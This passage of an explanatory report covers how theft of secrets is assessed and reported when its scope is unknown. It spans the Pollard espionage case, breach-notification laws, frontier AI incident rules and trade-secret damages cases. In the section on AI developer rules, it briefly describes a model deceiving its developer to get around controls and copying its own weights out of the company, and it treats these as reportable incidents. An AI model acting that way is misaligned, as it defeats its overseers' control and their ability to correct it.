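Finally, an agency that treats everything as stolen can't use the likelihood of each theft to decide what to fix first. It can still rank its secrets by how much harm their loss would do, but that order can be wrong. Suppose it has 100 to spend and two possible repairs, each costing 100. The first would save 1,000 if one secret was stolen, which has a 1 per cent chance, and the second would save 300 if another was stolen, which has a 60 per cent chance. Ranking by severity puts the first repair at the top, but its expected saving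 is 10, compared with 180 for the second.

### Two assessments of Jonathan Pollard

Jonathan Pollard, a civilian analyst in US naval intelligence, passed secrets to Israel from June 1984 until his arrest in November 1985. Investigators had an unusually good idea of what he took because he pleaded guilty and cooperated, and they could check his account with polygraph tests and records of the documents he had received. But they could not establish how much harm would come from an ally having the documents, or whether they would spread further.

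In January 1987, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger gave the judge a 46-page declaration, *Jonathan Pollard Sentencing Affidavit*. He argued that the damage was "complete the moment the information was given over", and that giving secrets to a friendly country might do as much harm as giving them to a hostile one. His reason was that the friendly country had no enforceable duty to protect them and would probably use them in ways the United States had not intended. He also warned that the information could endanger American troops. By the end, he described "substantial and irrevocable damage" that had already happened.

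The declaration argued for a long sentence as well as assessing the damage. The Pentagon's general counsel advised Weinberger to sign it because a less detailed account might lead the judge to think that disclosures to an ally had done little harm, and so to pass an "inappropriate sentence". Weinberger wrote that the crimes demanded severe punishment. He later said that the judge had formally asked him for a damage assessment, according to the Jewish Journal (1999).

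On 3 March, the day before sentencing, Weinberger went further, writing in the *Supplemental Declaration of Caspar W. Weinberger* that he found it difficult to conceive of a greater harm to national security. He argued in part that Pollard could still reveal more secrets if he were free. That is a reason to imprison him, but it concerns future disclosures, not the damage already done. Pollard received a life sentence.

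The CIA's *The Jonathan Jay Pollard Espionage Case* (1987) followed on 30 October, after Pollard had been sentenced. A second assessment, which naval investigators prepared for the Defense Department at about the same time, agreed with its findings. The CIA's assessors called the loss of so much classified material serious in itself, but they based their conclusions about specific damage on what Israel had gained and on the "harm and risk" to American interests. In the released passages, they mostly wrote that Pollard had put sources, methods and foreign relations "at risk". They described the spread of his material to other countries as a possibility.

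The assessors also reported what Pollard said about how Israel used his information. He told them that it had helped Israel plan its 1985 air raid on the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization near Tunis, and that an American manual on radio signals had let Israel begin trying to monitor a link between Moscow and Soviet advisers in Damascus. He also said that Israel had never asked about American military plans or cipher keys. The assessors warned that his claims about his value to Israel were probably somewhat distorted, so his account is weaker evidence than the inventory of documents.

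The CIA's inventory is hard to reconcile with Pollard's own estimate of the volume. The CIA counted more than 800 documents and an estimated 1,500 messages, but Weinberger cited Pollard's admission that the papers would fill a space six feet by six feet by ten feet. Packed solid, that space would hold about 1.6 million sheets, or roughly 700 for each item the CIA counted. Pollard may have been estimating loosely, or the inventory may have been incomplete.

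Pollard's lawyers attacked the worst-case reasoning in *Defendant Jonathan J. Pollard's Second Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing*. They complained that 15 months after the arrest, the government still relied on the phrases "may have," "could have," and "possibly has." Weinberger had not claimed that the United States had lost any agents or replaced any equipment. In the recent cases of John Walker and Ronald Pelton, by contrast, Soviet intelligence had received the secrets, and the United States had needed new communications links and interception sites. The lawyers called the absence of countermeasures "perhaps the truest barometer of the actual damage."

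They were right to ask for evidence of actual harm after so long, but whether officials took countermeasures is an unreliable measure of that harm. In the air-defence example, if the probability of theft is 70 per cent and rearranging the network costs 150, the ministry should do nothing, although its expected loss is 280. Countermeasures show that officials thought a response was worthwhile, but a lack of visible countermeasures may only mean that nothing affordable would have helped, or that they were secret.

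The lawyers also argued that Israel would protect information it considered vital to its survival, but the documents could have spread without Israel's consent. Richelson (2012), in *The Jonathan Pollard Spy Case*, notes that American officials feared a Soviet spy inside Israeli intelligence or defence, as had happened with several other allies. Suppose a document would do 40 units of damage to the United States if only Israel had it and 400 if the Soviet Union did, and there was a 10 per cent chance that it would reach Moscow. The probability-weighted damage is 76. The estimate would be 400 if assessors treated Israel as an enemy, as Weinberger came close to doing, and 40 if they ignored the risk of a Soviet spy.

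An article for the Middle East Forum also objected that the government's sentencing papers had changed the case from helping a foreign country, which Pollard had admitted, to injuring the United States, which prosecutors had never charged. The CIA's assessors discussed Israel's gains and America's losses in separate chapters, which is the better method because an ally's gain from a secret may not equal its owner's loss.

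The released text suggests that the CIA was more careful than Weinberger to distinguish risk from harm, but it doesn't show that the CIA thought the case less serious. The CIA assessment's sections "The Bottom Line" and "Damage Limitation" are still secret, as are most of the examples in Weinberger's declaration.

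## Reporting a breach before its scope is known

The CIA finished its assessment of Jonathan Pollard almost two years after his arrest. A company that finds an intruder in its network may have only three days to tell a regulator, often before it knows what the intruder took. Each reporting law has a trigger, the fact that creates the duty to report, and a deadline. Some laws also assign the burden of proof, which can determine whether a company reports a breach when evidence is missing.

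### Three general rules

Companies with shares listed in the United States report serious intrusions to investors under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Organisations that handle the personal data of people in Europe follow Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). American hospitals and health insurers follow the breach rule under HIPAA, a health-privacy law.

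| | SEC, Item 1.05 | GDPR, Article 33 | HIPAA breach rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material | The organisation becomes aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk | Someone improperly acquires, accesses, uses or discloses unencrypted patient information, unless the organisation shows a low probability of compromise |
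| Clock | Four business days after the decision | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible, with reasons for any delay | No unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days after discovery |
| Who must be told | Investors, through the public filing | The data protection authority, and the people concerned if the risk to them is high | The patients and the health department, plus local media if the breach affects more than 500 people in one state |
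| Corrections | An amended filing within four business days of determining the missing facts | Further information in phases, without undue further delay | Further letters to patients and an addendum to the department's report |

The SEC's reporting deadline is counted from when the company decides that the incident is material, not from when it discovers the incident, according to Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023). An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. A company could postpone the deadline by putting off this decision, so the rule requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay".

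The company also can't wait for its investigation to finish, according to Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure*. When the SEC adopted the rule in July 2023, it noted that a company may know enough to call an incident material before it has all the information, for example when an intruder has reached its "crown jewels". The first filing must identify any required facts that are still missing. The Attorney General can allow a delay if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

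A company that hasn't decided whether an incident is material can still disclose it voluntarily. In May 2024, an SEC official recommended that such companies use Item 8.01 of Form 8-K, a general heading, according to Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity*. Investors can then tell these disclosures from those of material incidents, which go under Item 1.05. Industry groups want to weaken the rule, and the SEC has posted a joint petition to rescind Item 1.05. The rule was still in force in April 2026, when SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, proposed changes in its *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026).

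The GDPR's 72-hour reporting period starts when an organisation becomes "aware" of a breach. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, defines this as being reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The organisation may investigate briefly before it reaches that point. It doesn't need proof of copying, because unauthorised access is itself a breach under the GDPR. The first notice can give approximate numbers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice only of high-risk breaches.

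HIPAA's rule goes furthest in dealing with missing evidence. Once somebody has improperly accessed patient information, the law presumes a breach. To avoid notifying patients, the organisation has to show a low probability of compromise by assessing at least four factors:

1. what the information was, and how easily it could identify people;
2. who used or received it;
3. whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it;
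4. how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

For example, a forensic examination of a stolen laptop that was later recovered might show that nobody opened the files. Until 2013, organisations had to notify patients only if they found a significant risk of harm. The health department replaced that test with the presumption, partly to make decisions more objective.

### When the evidence is missing

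Suppose an intruder spends a week inside a hospital database that holds 40,000 patients' files and doesn't record which files are opened. The hospital can't show that the intruder left any particular file alone, so HIPAA will probably require it to write to all 40,000 patients. This is close to treating the official grade "compromise cannot be ruled out" as a compromise.

If a listed company owns the hospital, the missing records create no similar presumption under the SEC's rule. The company has to file only if it decides that the incident is material, and it may reasonably decide otherwise. The GDPR falls between these two rules. A European hospital does not have to report until it is reasonably certain that the intruder reached personal data. After that, it must be able to justify any claim that the breach is unlikely to put patients at risk, which would be hard without logs.

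The choice of rule matters most when many organisations have poor records. Suppose there are 100 intrusions with no logs, and in 30 of them the intruder copied the data. A rule that presumes a breach produces 100 reports, 70 of them about data that nobody copied. A rule that requires proof of copying produces no reports and misses all 30 thefts. People who receive many false warning letters may stop reading them, but sending a letter is less disruptive than withdrawing a network of agents, so it makes sense to send one on weaker evidence.

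The burden of proof also affects whether organisations keep records. Good logs can spare a hospital from notifying thousands of people if the law presumes a breach. But if the law requires proof of copying, a company with good logs may find a theft it must report, while a company without them can truthfully say it found nothing.

### The rules for AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. California's has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes their shared template as a de facto national standard.

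All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which includes unauthorised access to model weights or their exfiltration, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The quoted condition appears in the text of SB 53 reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Under this part of the definition, a developer that watched a foreign intelligence service copy its best model would have nothing to report until someone was injured or killed.

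New York and Illinois start their 72-hour clocks when the developer has facts that support a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. New York's clock can also start when the developer definitely finds that one has occurred. A suspected theft of weights is not enough to support that belief, because a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger in all three laws also applies only to critical safety incidents.

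As an exception, a model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count as a critical safety incident even if no one is injured, provided the model's behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model copied its own weights out of the company this way, the developer might have to report it, though the same theft by a human would not count.

The EU's rules are broader for companies that have signed its code of practice. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these by their results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and does not mention stolen weights. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary way of complying with the Act, adds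 serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of weights. Signatories must report such a breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

The code defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. An intruder who opened the weights would apparently meet this definition even if nobody could prove copying. It is less clear whether a developer must report when it only suspects that an intruder reached the weights, though a cautious signatory would report anyway. The code covers developers who "suspect with reasonable likelihood" a causal connection between the model and a breach, but it doesn't plainly cover those who are unsure whether there was a breach at all.

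| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Clock and recipient | Must a developer report a suspected but unproven theft of weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days after discovery, to the Office of Emergency Services | No. Even a proven theft counts only if it leads to death or injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after a finding or reasonable belief, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | No, for the same reason |
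| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after reasonable belief, to the state emergency agency and the attorney general | No, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Without undue delay, to the AI Office | Probably not, unless one of the listed harms has followed |
| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that signed it | Five days, to the AI Office | Yes, if an intruder accessed the weights. Unclear if access is only suspected |
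| SEC, Item 1.05 | Applies to listed companies | Four business days after finding the incident material, to investors | Only if the company finds the incident material |

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign the code. A developer that hasn't signed could argue that only the Act's narrower definition applies to it. That argument carries some risk because the Commission's reporting template under Article 55 follows the code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

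The code handles incomplete facts better than the state laws do. A signatory must record which required information it does not yet have, update the report at least every four weeks, and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under the state laws, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it but doesn't have to. Under the code, though, an incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, so a final report could still leave open whether anyone copied the weights.

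For a listed developer, the SEC's rule may require more than the state laws. American courts judge whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its size, so even a fairly unlikely theft of a company's most valuable model could be material. The GDPR may also apply, most obviously if the intruder also reached customer records. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so the theft of weights alone might sometimes count as a breach of personal data.

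Congress may replace the state laws. A House bill introduced in July 2026 would require reports of critical incidents within 24 hours, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Whether either bill would help with stolen weights depends on whether it counts the theft as an incident.

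### Counts that grew

OPM's revised counts were not unusual. In December 2016 Yahoo announced that intruders had taken data from more than one billion accounts in August 2013. In October 2017 Yahoo, by then owned by Verizon, raised the figure to all three billion accounts that existed at the time of the theft. It did so because new information showed that the 2013 theft was larger than first reported, not because investigators had discovered another one.

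Yahoo's figure of "more than one billion" accounts was accurate as a confirmed minimum, but newspapers and customers treated it as an estimate of the total. Yahoo could have avoided this by adding that it had three billion accounts in 2013 and couldn't yet rule out the loss of any of them.

Okta, which runs login systems for other companies, underestimated a breach because its investigators reconstructed the theft incorrectly. An intruder had access to its customer support system from 28 September to 17 October 2023. On 3 November the company reported that the intruder had accessed files belonging to 134 customers, fewer than 1 per cent of the total. Later that month it disclosed that the intruder had also downloaded a report with the names and email addresses of nearly all users of the support system.

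Okta's logs had recorded the intruder downloading a report. To find out what it contained, investigators ran the report again, but with a filter the intruder had not used, so their list was shorter. They found the mistake when they noticed that the intruder's file was larger than theirs. Okta had also missed some of the intruder's activity for two weeks, because opening files through a different menu created a different kind of log entry. Investigators can therefore miss a theft even when the logs have recorded it. Comparing file sizes is a useful check on any reconstruction of a stolen file.

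The first number in an official breach report may be only a placeholder. Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, suffered a ransomware attack in February 2024. Its report to the health department that July listed 500 people because it was still counting. The company raised the number to 100 million in October and to about 190 million in January 2025. Anyone who uses a public register of breaches should check whether the organisation has finished its count.

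### The penalties over SolarWinds

A company can report too little by honest mistake, but in October 2024 the SEC accused four companies of knowing more than they disclosed. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update to software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company. Thousands of organisations installed the update, and the four companies later found the same hackers in their own systems.

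| Company | Penalty | What the company knew, according to the SEC | What it told investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | It had suffered two intrusions, and the hackers had taken gigabytes of data | Such attacks were a hypothetical risk |
| Avaya | $1 million | The hackers had accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage, as well as emails | The hackers had accessed a "limited number" of emails |
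| Check Point | $995,000 | The hackers had got into its network | Intrusions were a risk, described in generic terms |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | What kind of source code the hackers had taken, and how many encrypted passwords and other credentials they had accessed | There had been an attack, but without those details |

The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. Item 1.05 did not exist when they made these statements, so the SEC relied on older rules against misleading investors.

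Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They accused the SEC of judging the companies with hindsight and penalising them for leaving out details that would not have mattered to investors, and they thought it should treat hacked companies as victims of a crime. They warned that frightened companies would pad their filings with trivial details or start reporting trivial incidents.

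Their objection is fairly persuasive for Mimecast, which had already disclosed that the hackers took source code. It is much weaker for Unisys, because a company that knows hackers have taken its data has no good reason to describe such a theft as something that might happen.

A federal judge had criticised the SEC for relying on hindsight before the dissenters did. In July 2024, three months before the penalties, he dismissed most of a separate SEC lawsuit against SolarWinds, including the claims about what the company told investors after discovering the attack. He found that those claims relied on "hindsight and speculation". The SEC, by then under new leadership, dropped the rest of the lawsuit in November 2025.

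Vague disclosures are still risky, because the rules against misleading investors have not changed. In December 2024 the SEC also settled with the bank Flagstar, which paid $3.55 million. Flagstar had disclosed unauthorised access to its network and customer data but had not mentioned that the intruders copied data on about 1.5 million people. RiskTemplate (2026), a publisher of compliance guides, argues that companies get into trouble less for filing late than for filing something that doesn't match what they knew. None of these five companies was penalised for admitting it did not know how much it had lost.

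### From first alert to amended report

An invented case shows how the deadlines fit together. A publicly traded AI developer that has signed the EU code finds an intruder in March 2027. The intruder had 30 days of access to a system that stores model weights and to a database of support messages from 140,000 European customers. The company's records of outgoing transfers cover only 12 of those days.

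| Date | What the company learns or decides | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | An alert shows a contractor's account opening files at night | Investigate promptly and preserve the logs |
| Tuesday 2 March, 3 p.m. | The contractor's password was stolen. The intruder opened the weights and read at least 12,000 customers' messages | Notify the data protection authority by 3 p.m. on Friday and the AI Office by Sunday. It sends both reports on Friday |
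| Thursday 4 March | Directors decide that the incident is material | File Form 8-K by Wednesday 10 March |
| Friday 2 April | Nothing new | Update the AI Office, four weeks after the first report |
| Tuesday 20 April | Recovered backups provide transfer records for eight more days. They show that the intruder downloaded all 140,000 customers' messages, but no transfer of weights | Amend Form 8-K by Monday 26 April, and send the new count to the data protection authority without undue delay |
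| Friday 30 April | Ten days still have no transfer records | Update the AI Office again |

The developer owes no incident report to California, New York or Illinois, because nobody has been hurt. But all three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Announcing that the weights are safe might break that rule if the company knew it lacked records for most of the period.

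The hardest sentence to write is the one about the weights. "We have no evidence that the weights were stolen" would be true on 10 March, but it would also be true if the company had never looked. By the earlier method for weighing a clean search, finding nothing in records of 12 days out of 30 would lower even odds of theft only to 37.5 per cent. The filing should therefore describe the search:

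> An intruder opened the system that stores our model weights and had access for 30 days. We have found no record that the intruder copied the weights, but our transfer records cover only 12 of those days, so we do not know whether the intruder did.

By 26 April the company has records for 20 of the 30 days, and the same calculation gives a 25 per cent chance of theft. In the amended filing, the company can report that it has now searched more days and still found no copying, but it can't yet claim that no theft took place.

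Evidence of no theft would have to be something that a theft would probably have changed. Suppose the company recovered complete records for all 30 days and every route out of the storage system, and they showed that less than one gigabyte had left, while the weights take up 2,000. It could then write:

> Our records cover the whole period and every connection from the storage system. They show that less than one gigabyte left it. The intruder did not take a complete copy of the weights.

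The same care applies to the rest of the filing.

| What the company knows | Wording that fits | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder opened the files | "An intruder accessed the files" | "An intruder may have accessed the files" |
| The intruder copied customer messages | "The intruder copied customer messages" | "An intruder accessed our network" |
| A confirmed minimum of 12,000 people | "At least 12,000 of the 140,000 customers in the database. This number may rise" | "About 12,000 customers" |
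| Nobody has seen the data for sale or in use | "We have not seen the data in use. We have searched these sources, up to this date" | "The data has not been misused" |

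## Valuing stolen trade secrets when their use is unproven

A company can sue over copied files without knowing what became of them. But to win damages, it has to name a sum and connect it to the theft, which is hard when nobody can show that a rival used the files. The sum can also depend heavily on the valuation method. In one American case, the owner's expert valued the same secrets at $8.5 million based on the owner's lost profits and at $285 million based on the development costs the other company had avoided.

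### What the law offers

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) lets the owner of a trade secret sue anyone who misappropriates it. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Misappropriation includes acquiring a secret by improper means, so an owner can establish liability by proving copying alone. Most of the remedies in *18 U.S.C. § 1836. Civil proceedings* require proof of more than copying.

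| Remedy | What the owner gets | What the owner has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | An order not to use or disclose the secret, sometimes with steps to protect it | Actual or threatened misappropriation |
| Actual loss | Usually the profits it lost | That the misappropriation caused the loss |
| Unjust enrichment | The taker's gain, except any part already counted as the owner's loss | That the misappropriation caused the gain |
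| Reasonable royalty | A fair price for the taker's "unauthorized disclosure or use", in place of the other damages | Disclosure or use, and a sound basis for the price |

If the taker acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add punitive damages of up to twice the compensatory damages, as well as the owner's legal fees. An owner who can't prove any loss or gain gets no punitive damages, because the compensatory damages are zero.

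### One theft under each measure

Suppose a battery company has spent $200 million developing a coating process. An engineer copies the files and goes to work for a rival. With the files, the rival could launch a better battery six months early and earn an extra $10 million in profit each month. A licence for the process would have cost $25 million.

If the rival used the files, its head start was worth $60 million in profit. If half of that profit came from customers the owner would otherwise have served at the same profit margin, the owner's actual loss is $30 million, and it can claim the other $30 million as the rival's unjust enrichment. It can't claim its own loss plus the full $60 million, because that would count the first $30 million twice.

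The owner might instead claim the development costs the rival avoided. These could be up to $200 million, but would be lower if the rival already knew part of the process or would have found a cheaper route. A reasonable royalty would be $25 million, and would replace the other sums.

| Measure | If the rival used the files | If nobody can show that it did |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | $30 million | Only a loss that the copying itself caused, such as the cost of an investigation, if the court accepts it |
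| Head start | Another $30 million | Nothing |
| Avoided development costs | Up to $200 million in some courts, and possibly nothing in others | Probably nothing, since the rival saves no work by leaving the files unread |
| Reasonable royalty | $25 million | Nothing, unless the engineer disclosed the files to somebody |
| Injunction | Available | Available if there is a real threat of use or disclosure |

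The injunction is therefore the remedy most likely to survive. The royalty might also survive if the owner can prove that the engineer handed over the files, even if the rival never used them. The $200 million is the largest figure. It is also the easiest to document because it comes from the owner's accounts, but those accounts contain no evidence of what the rival did.

Owners can prove use without a witness who saw the rival open the files. A jury could infer it if the rival suddenly skipped two years of experiments or reproduced an odd mistake in the stolen recipe.

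### Syntel v. TriZetto

TriZetto sells Facets, software that health insurers use to process claims. Syntel, a subcontractor, had access to TriZetto's trade secrets to install and upgrade Facets for TriZetto's customers. The two companies fell out after Cognizant, a competitor of Syntel, bought TriZetto in 2014. Syntel kept using the secrets to win its own work. This history comes from the appeals court's opinion, reprinted in an appendix that TriZetto (2023) filed with the Supreme Court.

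Syntel destroyed documents and computers during the lawsuit. The trial judge ordered a neutral forensic examination, which found that Syntel had been building its own store of TriZetto's secrets. The judge then instructed the jury to treat the misappropriation of two of the 104 disputed secrets as established. Unlike an intelligence agency assessing a foreign theft, a court has the power to hold missing evidence against the party that destroyed it.

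Syntel argued that its contract allowed it to download and use the secrets, and did not deny doing so. In October 2020 the jury rejected that argument and awarded TriZetto $285 million for the development costs that Syntel had avoided. TriZetto had spent more than $500 million on Facets, but its expert counted only the costs from 2004 to 2014 and left out work that clients had paid for. The jury added $570 million in punitive damages, which the judge halved.

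In May 2023 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, threw out the $285 million. The judges agreed that Syntel had misappropriated the secrets, and both sides accepted that avoided costs are sometimes recoverable under the DTSA. But the only use the judges counted was one software upgrade for an insurer, on which Syntel earned $27 million in revenue and $823,899 in profit. TriZetto's expert put the company's lost profit on that job at $8.5 million. TriZetto still had its secrets, Facets had become more valuable, and a permanent injunction barred Syntel from using the secrets again. The judges concluded that TriZetto had suffered no harm beyond its lost profit that avoided costs could compensate.

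They accepted that a court might award avoided costs in other cases if the taker had used the secret to develop a competing product, if the theft had destroyed the secret's value to its owner, or if nobody could stop the taker from continuing to profit.

TriZetto could not automatically recover the $8.5 million in lost profits instead. It had told the trial court that claiming both lost profits and avoided costs would be double counting, and on appeal it did not ask for the lost profits as a substitute. The Second Circuit sent the case back for the trial judge to consider two other awards that the jury had made but not added to the total, a $142 million royalty under New York law and $59 million for copyright infringement. The royalty was exactly half of the avoided costs. Before using a court-awarded "royalty" as evidence of a secret's market price, readers should check whether the expert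 derived it from real licences or, as here, from development costs.

### The courts that went the other way

Three years earlier, the Seventh Circuit, which covers Wisconsin, had reached nearly the opposite result in Epic Systems v. Tata Consultancy Services. Epic makes health-records software. Tata, an Indian technology company, had used Epic's secrets to prepare a spreadsheet comparing Epic's product with its own. Tata hoped to enter the American market and win over one of Epic's clients, but failed. Epic suffered no economic harm, and an injunction barred Tata from keeping or using the secrets. The Seventh Circuit still upheld a $140 million award for the development costs Tata had avoided, because the secrets had given it a significant head start.

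In 2022, the Third Circuit similarly upheld a smaller award of $8.8 million in avoided costs for PPG Industries against a Chinese glass company, although PPG had not shown an actual loss and had also won a permanent injunction. Both decisions applied state law, but the relevant wording is close to the DTSA's. The Second Circuit expressly disagreed with both.

The case for awarding avoided costs is that a saved expense benefits a thief as much as a payment would. The Act also allows damages for "any unjust enrichment caused by the misappropriation", a phrase that does not mention harm to the owner. Without such awards, a company might risk stealing secrets because it would keep the savings if undetected and pay only the owner's modest lost profits if caught. TriZetto's trial judge had this in mind when she wrote that Syntel "should bear the business risk".

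The Second Circuit replied that this is punishment, for which the Act has separate damages. That answer is weaker than it looks, because the Act limits punitive damages to twice the compensatory award. With $8.5 million in lost profits, TriZetto could have received at most another $17 million, which might not deter a company hoping to avoid hundreds of millions in costs. Still, paying the owner its full development costs does look like a windfall when the owner keeps the secret and the thief has to give it up.

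The Second Circuit's approach makes more sense when an injunction will work. If the taker is a foreign company that can ignore American courts, it keeps the benefit of the owner's research indefinitely, so avoided costs become a more reasonable measure of what it gained. The Second Circuit's exceptions seem to allow for this.

Neither approach helps an owner who can't show any use at all. Syntel admitted using the secrets, and Tata had used them to make its spreadsheet. The jury also awarded Epic $100 million for Tata's use of other confidential information. The trial judge struck out that award, and the Seventh Circuit agreed, because the evidence did not show that Tata had used anything beyond what went into the spreadsheet. The closest thing to an exception is a 2018 Virginia ruling that let a door manufacturer pursue avoided costs against a company that had only taken early steps towards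 building a rival factory. Even there, the manufacturer could point to the company's use of the secrets in studying whether the factory would be profitable.

### Waymo v. Uber

Waymo's dispute with Uber over self-driving cars ended without a court valuing the alleged trade secrets. Waymo, Google's sister company, sued in February 2017, alleging that an engineer, Anthony Levandowski, had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to found a start-up that Uber then bought. Waymo had strong evidence of the downloads but more trouble showing that its designs had ended up in Uber's cars.

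Waymo sought about $1.9 billion from Uber. The companies settled in February 2018, on the fifth day of the trial. Uber agreed to give Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information in its vehicles. Uber's chief executive said he did not believe any trade secrets had reached the company.

The $245 million settlement is poor evidence of either the value of the files or the probability that Uber used them. It also reflects legal fees, bad publicity, the value of ending the dispute and Google's existing stake in Uber. For the same reasons, although the settlement was about 13 per cent of the damages Waymo sought, that doesn't mean the two sides put Waymo's chances of winning at 13 per cent.

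While the civil case was still under way, its judge, William Alsup, took the unusual step of recommending a criminal investigation, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts, and he pleaded guilty to one, which concerned one document that tracked the project's progress. He accepted that a reasonable estimate of the loss from that theft was up to $1.5 million. In August 2020 he was sentenced to 18 months in prison and ordered to pay a $95,000 fine and $756,499.22 in restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began his prison term.

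### xAI's suits against OpenAI and Xuechen Li

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has brought two cases over the alleged theft of secrets about its Grok chatbot. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, for allegedly copying confidential files to his own devices. According to xAI, he had admitted taking files when the company questioned him. The next month a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. This shows how far evidence of copying can take an owner. It was enough for a court to restrict what Li could do while the facts were unsettled, although the order put no price on the files, and no court is known to have awarded damages against him since.

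xAI's suit against OpenAI, which followed in September 2025, failed. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it on 15 June 2026. In her view, the complaint did not make it plausible that OpenAI had knowingly acquired xAI's secrets from people who used to work there, or had put them to use, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) adds that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything. xAI had already rewritten its complaint once. The dismissal was with prejudice, as Chen (2026), in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*, reported, so xAI cannot file the same claims again, though it could appeal.

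At this stage, a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they support a plausible claim. Some coverage said xAI had failed to "prove" its case, but it did not yet have to prove anything. The facts it alleged concerned what departing employees had done, and an employer does not acquire a secret merely by hiring somebody who has it. A message from an OpenAI recruiter asking for the files, or a record of the files arriving on OpenAI's systems, might have made the claim against OpenAI plausible.

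For owners in xAI's position, the best evidence of use is usually inside the rival's network, and a court will generally order the rival to produce it only after the complaint survives a motion to dismiss. TriZetto got its forensic examination because its case had already reached that stage. xAI's case against OpenAI was dismissed before reaching it, so the dismissal is only weak evidence that none of xAI's secrets reached OpenAI.

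AI companies will often have trouble proving use by other means. If a rival has copied a model's weights, a technical comparison of the two models may reveal the copying. But much of what an engineer can take is knowledge of how to train a model, including which expensive experiments failed. If a rival uses stolen notes to avoid repeating a failed experiment, its model will contain no trace of them.

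Development cost is an especially unreliable measure for this kind of secret. A lab might spend $200 million on experiments to find a training method that competitors discover independently six months later. If a rival stole the method, the head start is probably a fairer measure of what it gained, but a court would need evidence of when the rival would have found the method on its own. Experts who tried to divide the credit for China's warheads could not make the same kind of estimate.

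### Intended loss in criminal cases

Criminal courts can estimate the loss from a trade secret theft even if the secret was never used. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, the recommended sentence for theft rises with the loss, which judges have traditionally taken to be the larger of the actual loss and the intended loss. A 2015 amendment defined intended loss as the financial harm that the defendant "purposely sought to inflict", including harm that was unlikely or impossible. The guidelines also let judges consider what a trade secret cost to develop when estimating the loss.

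In United States v. Pu, the Seventh Circuit distinguished what stolen files had cost to develop from the loss the thief intended. Yihao Pu, a quantitative analyst, had copied confidential files from two trading firms and used some of them to trade on his own account, losing about $40,000. The trial judge set the intended loss at roughly $12 million, based on what the firms had spent developing the material, and sentenced him to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit overturned the sentence in 2016 because the firms still had their files and the judge had not identified evidence that Pu meant to cost them $12 million. It also rejected an order to pay more than $750,000 in restitution because the evidence did not establish the firms' actual losses.

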